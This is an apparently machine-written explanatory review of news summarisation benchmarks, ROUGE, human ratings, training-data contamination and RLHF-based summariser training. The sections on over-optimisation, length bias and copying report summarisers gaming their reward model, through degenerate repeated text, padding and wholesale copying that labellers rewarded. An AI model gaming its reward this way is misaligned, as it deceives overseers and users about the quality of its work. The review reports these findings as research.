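# Where instruction-tuned language models get their ability to summarise, and whether news benchmarks can measure it when the training data is unknown

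## News summarisation, its two main benchmarks, and how language models are trained

News summarisation is the task of writing a short text that gives the main points of a news article. Until the early 2020s, researchers mostly approached it by training a model on many thousands of articles paired with summaries. Now a user can paste an article into a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to continue a text, and ask for a three-sentence summary. The models that do this well are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them further to follow written instructions, often using people's judgements of their answers. It is hard to tell which part of the training supplies the skill. The skill is also hard to measure, because the usual tests use old news articles that may have been in the training data.

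### Two benchmarks made from news websites

A benchmark is a fixed, public set of test items with stored answers, on which researchers can compare their systems. In summarisation, each item pairs an article with a reference summary, which serves as the right answer. The pairs fall into a training split for fitting models, a validation split for choosing settings and a test split for the final score. Earlier news collections used summaries that people wrote specially for evaluation, but Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019), in *What is this Article about?*, point out that the cost limited them to a few hundred articles, too few to train a neural network. The two benchmarks that now dominate use text that newsrooms had already written.

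CNN/DailyMail began as a reading comprehension test. CNN and the Daily Mail print a few bullet points with each story, and Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 CNN and 220,000 Daily Mail articles with their bullets. They blanked out one name at a time in a bullet, and a model had to fill the gap from the article. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, slightly changed the script that built the dataset so that each story's bullets, in their original order, formed a summary of several sentences. Their version replaced names with codes such as "@entity5". See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, went back to the plain text, and their version has a few hundred more article-summary pairs. The dataset is split by date, with validation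 articles from March 2015 and test articles from April 2015. About nine in ten of the test articles come from the Daily Mail.

XSum, short for "extreme summarisation", pairs each news article with a one-sentence summary of what it is about. BBC stories open with an introductory sentence, usually written by the story's author, and the page's code labels it. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, gathered 226,711 archived BBC articles, used that sentence as the reference summary and kept the rest as the article. They assigned articles to the splits at random.

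| | CNN/DailyMail (plain text) | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | CNN from 2007 and Daily Mail from 2010, both to April 2015 | BBC, 2010 to 2017 |
| Reference summary | the story's highlight bullets | the story's opening sentence, removed from the article |
| Training / validation / test pairs | 287,226 / 13,368 / 11,490 | 204,045 / 11,332 / 11,334 |
| Average article | 781 tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) | 431 words |
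| Average reference | 56 tokens in 3.75 sentences | 23 words in one sentence |
| Reference words absent from the article | about 17% | about 36% |

Removing the opening sentence has side effects. One XSum reference reports that a small plane, forced to land "on a beach in Portugal", killed a man and a child. The rest of the article doesn't contain the word "Portugal", so a summariser has to infer it from a mention of Lisbon. Models trained on these truncated articles can also do badly on complete ones. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, gave such a model complete BBC stories, and around 30% of its outputs were very poor, including one that read only "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus".

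Journalists did not write the bullets or the opening sentences as reference answers for a test, and raters often give them low ratings. Researchers still use both benchmarks. For example, *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) uses XSum as the starting point for a Hindi dataset.

### ROUGE

The standard automatic score is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of measures that count what a summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Each count yields two fractions. Recall is the shared items divided by the items in the reference, and precision is the shared items divided by the items in the candidate summary. Papers usually report their harmonic mean,

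F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

often multiplied by 100. Nallapati and colleagues preferred F1 because recall alone unfairly favours long summaries.

Suppose the reference is "the minister resigned on Monday", Candidate A is "the minister quit on Monday", and Candidate B is "the minister resigned on Sunday". All three have five words, so each candidate's precision, recall and F1 are equal.

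| | Shared words | ROUGE-1 | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the minister quit on Monday" | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| B: "the minister resigned on Sunday" | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

Candidate A is correct and Candidate B is false, yet they tie on ROUGE-1 and on ROUGE-L, where both score 0.8, and B scores higher on ROUGE-2. ROUGE weights all words equally, so a wrong day lowers the score no more than a synonym does. On ROUGE-2 it lowers the score less, because the wrong day ends the sentence and breaks only one word pair, while the synonym is in the middle and breaks two.

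A good summary can even get a ROUGE score of zero. See and colleagues give the example of a CNN investigation into people-smuggling, whose reference summary is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". The summary "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" is a fair alternative but shares no words with it. Copying from the article is safer on CNN/DailyMail. In the same paper, the first three sentences of each article scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, while the paper's best model scored 39.5. On XSum, Narayan and colleagues got only 16.3 by using the first remaining sentence of each article. They had hoped for a low score because the benchmark was meant to discourage copying.

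How closely ROUGE matches human ratings depends on the benchmark. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) ranked systems by ROUGE-L and by human ratings, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. When people rated how well the summaries selected important content, tau was 0.72 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.30 on XSum. For factual accuracy on XSum, it was −0.27, so the systems rated more accurate tended, if anything, to have lower ROUGE-L scores.

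Some recent evaluations use other automatic scores. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, and a detector that checks the summary for statements the article doesn't support. BERTScore gives more credit than ROUGE for a synonym like "quit", but it still needs a reference. A model that reproduced the reference from memory would get a perfect score on either measure without using the article.

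### What human raters judge

Raters can catch problems that word counts miss if the evaluator asks about the right things. A summary is faithful if the article supports everything in it. Raters in *From Instructions to Constraints* (2024) answered yes or no to the question "Are the facts in the summary consistent with the facts in the news article?" If the article reports that the minister resigned on a Monday, Candidate A gets a yes and Candidate B a no. Coherence is how well the summary works as a piece of writing. Under the rater guidelines in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be a heap of related information. Relevance is the selection of important content, and summaries lose marks for redundancy and excess detail.

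Raters usually score coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Fabbri and colleagues used the same scale for faithfulness, which they call consistency. Zhang and colleagues instead asked three raters per summary whether it was faithful, yes or no, and averaged the answers, so a faithfulness of 0.97 in their results means that 97% of the answers were yes.

People disagree about the quality of summaries more than an average rating suggests. Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts rate summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail test articles. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the crowd workers reached 0.49 and the experts, at first, only 0.41. The experts reached 0.71 in a second round, but they were reviewing their disagreements and could see one another's scores, so that figure overstates how much independent experts would agree.

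Scoring the criteria separately matters because a rater asked only which summary is better may let smooth prose make up for missing content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human reference summaries with the output of five recent models. Raters put the human summaries ahead on faithfulness and on informativeness, which is close to relevance, but put two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ahead on coherence. The five datasets in that comparison include neither CNN/DailyMail nor XSum, so it does not settle how well the models summarise single news articles. Liu and colleagues also warn that faithfulness to the article is narrower than truth. A human writer may add correct background that the article lacks, and a rater who checks only against the article will count it as an error.

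### From pretraining to human feedback

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and by far the largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it. It learns through adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Much of the text comes from the web. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Copies of news pages can end up in such a mix unintentionally.

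Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute this to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. When Zhang and colleagues asked the largest GPT-3 base model to summarise a Daily Mail story about a £140,000 handbag, it produced a passable summary with one false claim, that the bag was the most expensive in the world. It then added a question, "What is the main idea of the article?", as a worksheet might. Users learned to make use of the tendency to continue text. Retkowski (2023), in *The Current State of Summarization*, mentions ending the prompt with "TL;DR:", internet shorthand that often comes before a summary.

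In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, the model still learns by predicting tokens, but the text it learns to predict is now an example of a good reply to a request. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labellers.

The third stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked several of the model's outputs, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people prefer. The language model then answered about 31,000 prompts, which needed no human answers or rankings, and the training algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The term "instruction tuning" covers further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, whether by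 supervised fine-tuning, human feedback or both, so a claim that it improved summaries doesn't specify which of the two methods was responsible for the improvement.

### One article, several training histories

Evaluators usually test these models zero-shot, with an instruction but no worked examples in the prompt. For CNN/DailyMail, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the article followed by "Summarize the article in three sentences." In their five-shot tests, they put five articles with summaries first. "Zero-shot" describes only the prompt, so a model trained on a hundred thousand reference summaries can still be tested zero-shot.

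Suppose the BBC story about the plane on the beach is in XSum's test split. The test is clean if the training data contained none of the following: the story, its opening sentence, or any judgement of its summaries. If pretraining included a copy of the story's body from a site that had dropped the opening sentence, there is overlap, the presence of any benchmark material in the training data. In this case, the article is no longer new to the model, but the reference still is.

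Training on a copy of the complete BBC page is worse, because the page includes the reference summary directly above the article. This kind of overlap is contamination, meaning that it gives the model information about the right answer to a test item. CNN/DailyMail has the same weakness. Its reference bullets were published with the stories they summarise, so an ordinary copy of the original page can also contain both article and summary.

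Task exposure is training on the same task with other items. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model on XSum's 204,045 training pairs and leave out the test split. The model would learn nothing about the test articles, but it would learn that the expected answer is a single sentence of about 23 words in the BBC's style, and that alone can raise its ROUGE score. T0, an instruction-tuned model from 2022, had standard summarisation datasets among its training tasks. When Goyal and colleagues ran it on new BBC articles, 26% of the words in its summaries did not occur in the article, a difference they trace to XSum, since the figure was 16% for an instruction-tuned GPT-3 that, as far as they knew, had no such training.

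Human feedback can also create preference overlap. Raters compare two machine-written summaries of the plane story, and a developer fits a reward model to their choices. Training with that reward model pushes the language model towards the kind of summary that raters preferred for this article, even if the BBC's sentence never appears in the training data.

The evaluator's prompt is the same in all these cases, so all the results could be reported as "zero-shot". Goyal and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-3's undisclosed training data included the test articles and summaries from the standard benchmarks, so they collected new articles. A good score on CNN/DailyMail or XSum may mean that a model is skilled at summarising news or that its training data included the test, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

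## Training a summariser with human feedback, step by step

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes each stage of training for a set of OpenAI models, which makes it easier to see what human feedback adds to a summariser. The researchers trained the models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on CNN/DailyMail articles without any fine-tuning on news. The models are small by today's standards, but InstructGPT's training followed the same plan, and researchers were still using the human comparisons of Reddit summaries in 2026.

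Stiennon and colleagues objected that supervised fine-tuning on reference summaries does not distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym. The model also learns to imitate the careless summaries in the training set. The researchers wanted to train on people's opinions of summaries instead.

### Posts, a starting model and comparisons

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR". From a public collection of about 3 million such posts, Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, and posts whose summaries were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48. They held back about 5% of the remaining 123,169 posts for validation. Around two-thirds of the posts are about relationships, so the material is very different from news.

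The team fine-tuned GPT-3-style base models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on these posts and summaries. The resulting supervised models generated the first summaries for people to compare and were the starting point for the reward models and the final summarisers.

In each comparison, a hired labeller chose the better of two summaries of the same post. The summaries came from the supervised models, later versions of the summariser, simple baselines and the Reddit users themselves. The researchers collected comparisons in batches, retraining on all the data so far before sending out new summaries. They collected 64,832 comparisons in total.

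The researchers put much of their effort into selecting and training the labellers. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had favoured summaries that the researchers thought poor. For this project, labellers were paid to complete training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who met a standard of speed and agreement stayed on. Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the post, because someone who already knows the story can miss an ambiguity. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

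Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a sample of summary pairs written by the smaller supervised model, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference does not show that the labellers were better judges than the researchers. Many pairs are close in quality, which limits how well any reward model can predict one person's choice.

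### The reward model

The reward model is a copy of the supervised model with an extra output layer that turns a post and a summary into a single number, r. For a post x, a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected summary y₀, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that the labeller prefers y₁. If the reward model scores the preferred summary 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.0, and the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(1.0), or 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, using natural logarithms. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all comparisons.

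| Score gap in favour of the preferred summary | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |

The loss depends only on the gap between two summaries' scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries average 0. A summary that scores 2.0 should therefore beat one of average reference quality about 88% of the time.

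The reward model learned some distinctions that can't be detected by counting words. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time. In another artificial test, it preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

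### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

The last stage is reinforcement learning on the summariser's own outputs. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It makes the tokens of a summary more probable if the summary scored above a separate network's estimate and less probable if it scored below, and it limits the size of each adjustment. This stage needs no human-written summaries, so the researchers could bring back posts that they had excluded only because of their summaries. They had 287,790 posts for this stage and ran it until the model had generated a million summaries.

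The summariser does not receive the raw score r. Its reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)].

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the summariser in training gives to summary y of post x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised starting model gives to the same summary. The logarithm of their ratio, in units called nats, measures how far the summariser has moved from the starting model on that summary. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for moving, and the main runs used 0.05.

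A summary that scores 2.0 and has a log ratio of 40 nats incurs a penalty of 0.05 × 40 = 2.0, so its net reward is zero. A summary of average reference quality that both models were equally likely to write would earn the same net reward. If the first summary is 40 tokens long, each token has become, on average, about 2.7 times more probable. A summary with the same score but a log ratio of only 10 nats would have a net reward of 1.5.

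The log ratio, averaged over the summariser's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so researchers call this term the KL penalty. The final models ended up 18 nats (1.3B) and 14 nats (6.7B) from their starting points, and the penalty reduced their reward by an average of 0.9 and 0.7 points respectively. The penalty discourages the summariser from settling on a single way of writing and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score.

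### What the feedback achieved on Reddit posts

Labellers preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. On a seven-point quality scale, 45% of the 6.7B feedback model's summaries received the top mark, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users. The gain was largest in coverage, the amount of important information a summary includes.

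Some of that gain came from length. The feedback models wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and longer summaries can cover more. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labeller's choice from which models wrote the two summaries and from the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. The feedback models' preference rates fell by about 5 percentage points, leaving the 6.7B model at about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of its lead over the supervised model.

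The experiment lacks the comparison that would best isolate the effect of the feedback. The supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free, while the feedback models learned from thousands of hours of work by trained and monitored labellers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fair test, they would have needed to pay labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, then fine-tune a model on those. They judged this too expensive. Their results establish that training on careful comparisons works better than training on ordinary Reddit summaries, but the advantage could come from better data as well as from reinforcement learning.

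### From Reddit to news

The news test checked whether the models had learned something about summarising in general. The models trained on CNN/DailyMail wrote summaries about twice as long as those of the Reddit-trained models. This made direct comparisons difficult, so labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Fine-tuned on news summaries? | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
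|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, supervised on Reddit | no | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B base model | no | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B, human feedback on Reddit | no | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B, supervised on CNN/DailyMail | yes | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | – | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model | yes | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | – | 475 | 6.23 |

The supervised model, trained to imitate Reddit summaries, scored slightly below the base model on news, though the base model had example summaries in its prompt. Adding human feedback on Reddit posts raised the score by 0.84 points, almost to the level of a model of the same size trained on the benchmark's own references. The feedback model's summaries were also much shorter, and its ratings rose with length, so it might have scored higher if it had written more.

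The models were not fine-tuned on news, but their pretraining text included Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. They may therefore have seen CNN and Daily Mail stories with their bullet-point summaries. This possibility casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the 0.84-point gain, because the supervised and feedback models started from the same base model, and any news pages in its pretraining text were common to both.

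To explain the references' low marks, Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 comparisons between a reference and the article's first three sentences. In 20 of them, the labellers had scored the three sentences at least 3 points higher. In 13 of these, the reference left out a key point, often because the bullets were written for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10, it contained information not in the article. One Daily Mail story was about a Dutch firm that hired pole-dancing robots for a London event. The reference described what the robots were made of and who had created them, but not the firm or the event, and it scored 3. The feedback model's single sentence covered both and scored 5.

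The reward model also transferred to news. Given pairs of CNN/DailyMail summaries, the 6.7B version matched the labeller's choice 66.5% of the time, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). ROUGE matched it 55.2% of the time. However, always picking the longer summary would have matched the labellers' choices 62.4% of the time, so much of the reward model's agreement with them may come from a shared preference for longer summaries. The team released both the news ratings and the Reddit comparisons, so later developers could include them in their own training data.

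### Newer recipes and further tests of transfer

Later developers have simplified the procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, drops both the separate reward model and the loop of writing and scoring. It trains the summariser directly on the comparisons, with the loss

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)]),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the fixed starting model. This is the reward-model loss with β times the log ratio in place of the score r. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of the preferred summary by 6 nats and lowered that of the rejected one by 4. The gap is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1.0, which gives the same 73% and the same loss of 0.31 as before. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the reward model and the loop, but drops PPO's extra network. It writes several summaries of each post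 and rewards those that score above the group's average.

Another change is AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the preferences instead of people. This is much cheaper than thousands of hours of human labelling, but the trained model can acquire the labelling model's tendencies.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, again trained on Reddit posts and tested on news, this time with LLaMA, a 7B base model from Meta. They used the comparisons and penalty weight from the 2020 experiment but replaced the human judges with GPT-4. They found that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, and its advantage grew as the test material became less like the training material.

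Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran the most detailed recent test in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained two newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on the same Reddit comparisons. GPT-5-nano then chose between each model's summary of a CNN/DailyMail article and the reference summary. The table gives the percentage of articles for which it chose the model's summary.

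| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16% | 39% |
| Supervised, Reddit only | 36% | 39% |
| Supervised then PPO, Reddit only | 60% | 42% |
| Supervised then GRPO, Reddit only | 59% | 43% |
| Supervised, Reddit and CNN/DailyMail | 57% | 40% |

The Llama column resembles the 2020 result in that feedback on Reddit posts helped on news at least as much as supervised training that included the benchmark's own summaries. With OLMo, no method in the table changed the score by more than about 4 points, so the size of the transfer depends heavily on the base model.

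The Llama figures also need to be read with care. The PPO model beat the references on 60% of news articles but only 44% of Reddit posts, compared with 60% of Reddit posts for the supervised model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this partly to unstable training that made the model lose the Reddit style. The DPO model did better on Reddit (90%) than on news (58%). The GRPO model's results, 63% on Reddit and 59% on news, are the clearest evidence that the skill carried over. Karouzos's team checked their AI judge against people on question answering, not on summaries. The judge also compared the models' summaries with the kind of references that Stiennon's labellers rated below an article's first three sentences.

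Karouzos and colleagues also tried a form of AI feedback on news articles. A larger "teacher" model summarised CNN/DailyMail articles, and the researchers labelled its summaries as preferred and the benchmark's reference summaries as rejected. Llama's win rate on news rose to 83% after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries alone, and reached 84% with a tenth of them. This task exposure raised the win rate more than any amount of Reddit feedback did. An evaluator who does not know whether a developer trained on machine-written news summaries could easily credit the resulting score to human feedback.

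### Over-optimisation and length bias

A reward model only estimates what people like, and a summariser trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarisers against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, then asking labellers to compare the results with the references. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, the reward model predicted continued improvement while the labellers' ratings fell, until its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences.

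Summaries are easy to recognise as bad when the model has been trained much too far against the reward. Given a post by a 28-year-old Reddit user who wanted to learn gymnastics, a summariser about 250 nats from its starting point wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a plea for help full of swearing. It used almost the same wording for posts about a broken fridge and a rent dispute. Milder cases are harder to spot. The reward keeps rising even as the summaries get worse, so a developer has to collect fresh human judgements at several points in training and stop when those judgements become less favourable.

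ROUGE is a worse target for optimisation than the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had the supervised model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post, then kept the one that scored highest, using either ROUGE or the reward model to score them. As the number of summaries grew, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model.

One such mistake is a bias toward longer summaries. The researchers asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model and a fresh set of people preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, both preferred it about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the 6.7B reward model only 66%. Training a summariser against such a model encourages padding. Evaluators can check for this by reporting average lengths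 beside the ratings and estimating the preference at equal length.

### Copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran the earlier project that went wrong, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 60,000 human choices for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and summarising CNN/DailyMail articles. Most of their models went from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no supervised stage. New labels arrived continuously during training, which made it difficult to check the labellers' work in time.

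Labellers preferred the model's news summaries to the reference summaries on 84% of articles, and its Reddit summaries to the users' own on 96% of posts. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It took 98% of the sentences in its news summaries, and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries, whole from the source text. It chose what to copy with some skill, usually skipping greetings and other preamble. Even so, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the model's news summaries, by 60% to 40%.

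Summaries that copy from the article are likely to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 news summaries from each model and found 29 accurate from the copying model and 19 from a supervised one, which often mixed up names when it paraphrased. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, as OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) also explains. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers took copying as a quick sign of accuracy, which would help explain why the human-written references did so badly.

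The preference rates alone would not have revealed any of this. The researchers found it by comparing the model's summaries with the first three sentences of the source, counting how many summary sentences appeared word for word in the source, and reading the outputs themselves. Starting from a supervised model reduced the copying to 30% of sentences on news and 6% on Reddit. Training with feedback need not produce a model that mostly copies. In the 2020 experiment, which had a supervised stage and closer supervision of labellers, the 6.7B feedback model copied less from news articles than either the base model or the supervised one.

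### Less variety and a flatter tone

Kirk and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and comparing their wording, meaning and logical consistency. RLHF made the outputs for a single input much more alike than supervised fine-tuning did. On some measures, outputs for different inputs became more alike too.

Karouzos and colleagues found the same tendency with other training methods. On a scale where 0 means that all the summaries of an article have the same meaning, the supervised Llama model scored 0.46 and the DPO model 0.24. After DPO on the teacher's news summaries, the score was below 0.1. That model began its summaries of stories about food fads, a Greek island and football technology with the same words, "The article discusses". The teacher's stock phrases appeared in about 10% of the summaries from models trained this way, and in 0.2% of the human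 references. Each summary reads well by itself, so a judge is unlikely to object to the repetition without comparing summaries of many articles.

Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the loss of variety. A blog post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that a GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning lost more variety than RLHF models did. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, distinguishes variety in each token prediction from variety in finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. For news, some loss of variety may even be welcome, since sixteen summaries of one story should not contradict one another.

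Training with feedback may also make summaries less emotional. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles that had a clear emotional tone. They scored the sentiment of each summary with a classifier and measured the variance of the scores, which is low when a model makes everything neutral. They report that the variance was 30–40% lower after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning, and 25–30% lower after DPO. Three annotators who read 50 pairs of summaries also found the supervised model more expressive, giving it an average of 3.4 for expressiveness, compared with 2.1 for the RLHF model.

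The drop in variance depends strongly on the weight of the KL penalty. The supervised model's variance was 0.210. With PPO it was 0.184 at a weight of 0.05, 0.121 at 0.10 and 0.073 at 0.20, reductions of 12%, 42% and 65%. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute most of this flattening to the KL penalty, and found that relaxing the penalty on emotive words brought the variance back up to 0.158. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the flattening.

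This explanation is hard to reconcile with the penalty's function, which is to keep the summariser close to the supervised model. A heavier penalty should bring the variance closer to 0.210, and a heavy enough one should leave the model unchanged, but the measured variance moves further from 0.210 as the penalty increases. Until someone explains why, the flattening is better supported than its proposed cause. An evaluator can check for flattening by running the same classifier on both the articles and the summaries, because a neutral summary is a fault only when the article was not neutral.

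## How instruction tuning adds summarisation to a general model

A general model has to infer from the prompt that the user wants a summary, how long it should be and what it should cover. The Reddit summarisers of 2020 didn't need to do this because their only task was to summarise posts. Developers teach a general model to do it by training it on many tasks phrased as instructions. Some developers take the tasks from academic datasets, others from requests that people have typed into a product. The choice affects how well the model follows requests and how much it trains on the benchmarks.

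### Benchmarks rewritten as instructions

Academic datasets already pair inputs with answers, so researchers only need to add the instruction. The best-known early mixtures of these datasets are those used to train T0 and FLAN. According to Retkowski, T0's developers put instruction templates around the pairs in CNN/DailyMail and in SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with short summaries. They also used XSum. Google's FLAN follows the same method and includes all three datasets.

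A template is fixed text with a gap for the article. One template might put "Summarise this article in one sentence" before the BBC story about the plane on the beach, and another might put "What is this about?" after it. Either way, the model learns to reproduce the BBC's opening sentence through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because the training mixture also contains question answering, classification and other tasks, the model has to use the instruction to tell which task to do.

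Templates produce training data with little work, since one template can be applied to all 204,045 XSum training pairs. But they vary only the wording of the request, and the answer stays as the newsroom wrote it. The model trains on one-sentence answers to BBC stories and answers of three or four sentences to CNN stories, however the request is worded. It gets little practice at writing five sentences when asked for five, or at covering only one of the people in a story.

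### Requests from a product's users

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started with prompts and hired labellers to write or judge the answers. The labellers had to write the first prompts themselves, because few users sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Later, most prompts came from customers who tried early InstructGPT models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on their data. The team took at most 200 prompts from any user and kept each user's prompts in a single data split.

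Contractors sorted the customer prompts in the ranking dataset by use. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% and summarisation 4.2%. If 4.2% of all 33,000 or so ranking prompts and all 13,000 demonstrations concerned summaries, that would be about 1,400 prompts and 550 demonstrations. CNN/DailyMail alone has 287,226 training pairs. But each customer's request had its own purpose, and the labellers wrote and ranked answers with that purpose in mind.

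### One summarisation request in three steps

Suppose a customer pastes in an article about a minister's resignation and types: "Summarise this in two sentences, focusing on who will take over."

If the request is in the demonstration set, a labeller writes the two sentences, and GPT-3 learns to predict them from the prompt. This step can teach the form of an answer. The model learns to begin with the summary, to stop when the summary is complete, and not to add a question of its own, as the base model did with the handbag story. From many demonstrations, it can also learn to give short answers when asked for them. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times over. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting the wording of demonstrations it had not trained on, but the labellers still judged its answers to be better after further passes, so how well a model predicts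 a particular person's words is evidently a poor guide to whether people will like its summaries.

In the ranking step, labellers put four to nine of the model's answers in order. A made-up set of four answers shows what the order can convey.

| Answer | Length | Main subject | Accurate? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 sentences | the successor | yes | 1 |
| B | 2 sentences | the resignation | yes | 2 |
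| C | 5 sentences | the successor | yes | 3 |
| D | 2 sentences | the successor | no, wrong name | 4 |

The four answers make six pairs. Ranking A above B rewards the requested focus, ranking it above C rewards the requested length, and ranking it above D rewards faithfulness. Because the reward model scores each answer together with the prompt, it can learn that B would be the better summary if the customer had not mentioned a successor. A labeller who likes more detail might rank C first, and the reward model would then learn to ignore the length limit.

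Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so 1,400 summarisation prompts would yield between 8,400 and about 50,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 for summarisation alone. The InstructGPT comparisons also carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons would, because pairs from one prompt share the same few answers. When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they processed each prompt's pairs as a group.

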